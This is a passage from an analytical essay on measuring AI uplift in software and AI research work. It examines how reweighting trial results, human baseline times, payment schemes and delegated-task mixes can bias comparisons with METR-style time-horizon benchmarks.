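Reweighting assumes that tasks of the same type respond to AI in the same way in the trial and in the benchmark. This may be false if the tasks differ in a way the researchers didn't record. Suppose that half of the trial's unfamiliar, well specified tasks had automatic tests and a ratio of 0.4, while the other half had no tests and a ratio of 0.8. If the two halves contain equal numbers of hours, the average for the type is 0.6. But if all of the benchmark's tasks have tests, the correct ratio for that type is 0.4, and the benchmark average should be 0.48 instead of 0.66.

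This is a realistic danger because benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can check. Researchers running a trial can easily record whether a task has automatic tests and whether a stranger could understand its description. Other differences are harder to record, such as how much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the developers' heads.

Withheld tasks cause the same problem. If developers in METR's second trial held back the tasks in each type that suit AI best, the time ratio for every type is too high, and reweighting the types can't correct this.

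Task length alone is a poor guide for matching a trial to a benchmark, although benchmarks such as METR's already record it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trial of short tasks might find that AI helps equally with all of them, but that would not justify extending the result to day-long tasks.

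Weighting a trial's results can't estimate the effect of AI assistance on tasks that the trial didn't include. METR's 2025 trial asked developers to split their work into pieces of about two hours. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added much longer tasks to the benchmark, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

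Suppose that day-long tasks make up 70% of a benchmark's hours and that the trial gives a ratio of 0.66 for the other 30%. An agent might save most of a day on a long, clearly specified task, or it might make an early mistake that the developer doesn't discover until the evening. If the ratio on the long tasks could be anything from 0.1 to 1.5, the overall ratio could be anything from 0.27 to 1.25, so the result on the two-hour tasks does little to narrow down the overall ratio.

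The new suite also includes tasks that depend on judgement, which are nearly absent from a trial of bug fixes and small features. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An expert working with AI might still do such tasks faster, for instance by having it write the code for a test that the expert designed, but a trial would have to include these tasks to measure that.

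### Who supplied the human times?

Both the time horizon and the weights in the formula depend on how long tasks take people without AI. These human baselines depend on who did the work as well as on the tasks.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different benchmark, describes METR's baseline participants as professional contractors with about five years' experience on average. They were experts in the field but usually hadn't built the software they worked on, unlike the maintainers in METR's trial. Suppose a maintainer fixes a bug in an hour by hand and in 1.2 hours with AI, while a contractor new to the project needs three hours without AI. Dividing the maintainer's time with AI by the contractor's baseline gives 0.4, which would look like a large saving even though AI slowed the maintainer down by 20%.

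Comparing new participants' times with AI to the benchmark's existing times without AI would save money but give up random assignment. Differences between the two groups in skill, familiarity or pay could then be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Some baseline times include help from AI. In RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks included in METR's original suite, people could use language models while METR timed them. If a task takes ten hours without AI, eight with the models of the time and four with a current agent, the ratio of time with the agent to time without AI is 0.4. Using the published baseline of eight hours would give 0.5 and understate the time saved.

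How experts are paid affects who finishes a task. Suppose half of them need four hours and the other half need 12. With hourly pay, everyone may finish, and the average is then eight hours. With a fixed prize for finishing, the slower half may give up after five hours because they decide the prize isn't worth the effort. If the researchers then average only the successful attempts, the baseline for the task is four hours. A bonus for speed can also shorten the times of people who finish.

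METR's original method averaged only successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym, estimates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed had been consistently faster or slower than average, by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

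That difference follows from the curve at the start of this section, which depends only on the ratio $t/h$. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The growth would change if the error depended on task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, but couldn't test this without more data.

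Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few long tasks, and that researchers more often estimated how long these take humans than measured it. This is one reason she doesn't take the estimated 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Guessing task times distorts a reweighted time ratio less than it distorts a time horizon. In the earlier benchmark with 90 short and ten long tasks, doubling the estimated length of the long tasks raises their share of the hours only from 84% to 91%. If the long tasks have a ratio of 0.5 and the short tasks have a ratio of 1, the overall ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.54. The error is larger when the effects on short and long tasks differ more, but it's usually smaller than the uncertainty in those effects.

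A trial can also improve the benchmark's human baselines. Its AI-disallowed condition shows how long tasks take people whose experience, familiarity and pay the researchers know. If some of the tasks come from the benchmark, the researchers can check how much the old baselines differ from the times of the experts they care about.

### Which mix of tasks should be the target?

A trial that tests whether a benchmark predicts uplift should use the same mix of tasks as the benchmark. But most readers care about benchmarks because of what they might reveal about real work, and for that purpose the benchmark's mix is only a convenient stand-in. A trial meant to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, for example, needs the mix of work that AI researchers do.

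OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the best public data on what such researchers hand over to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed the following shares of their tasks without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
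| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

With differences that large, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If a tenth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the overall rate would be 30%. If researchers then delegated more monitoring, so that each type made up half of the tasks, the rate would be 52%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't show that the agents' ability doubled. Reweighting both months to the same mix of tasks would remove the part of the rise caused by a change in the mix, if the task types are narrow enough.

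The tasks people delegate also don't represent all their work, because people delegate where they expect an agent to succeed. Suppose researchers delegate work that would have taken 40% of their hours, and AI cuts the time for that work by 70% but doesn't affect the rest. A trial weighted to the delegated tasks would find that the ratio of time with AI to time without it is 0.3. For the researchers' whole job, the ratio is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.72. The 0.3 is correct for the delegated tasks, but an estimate of how much faster the research gets done should use 0.72.

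The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic weighted each task by the time it would take a person. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The figure relies partly on ratings by Claude itself, and it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate for tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate. Still, the reweighting formula requires weights of this kind, and a company could combine them with time ratios from a trial.

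The weights should cover work that agents rarely do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings, and that high-level planning was rare. A trial that took its target mix from these records would give planning almost no weight, even though researchers still do it themselves and it may limit how fast the rest of the research can go.

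A better source for the weights is a record of how researchers spend their hours, including planning, reading and meetings. OpenAI's published figures don't provide this. The company counts classified contributions to each research area in workweeks, but describes the count as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full record of time worked. Even OpenAI would need something like a time diary to set the weights.
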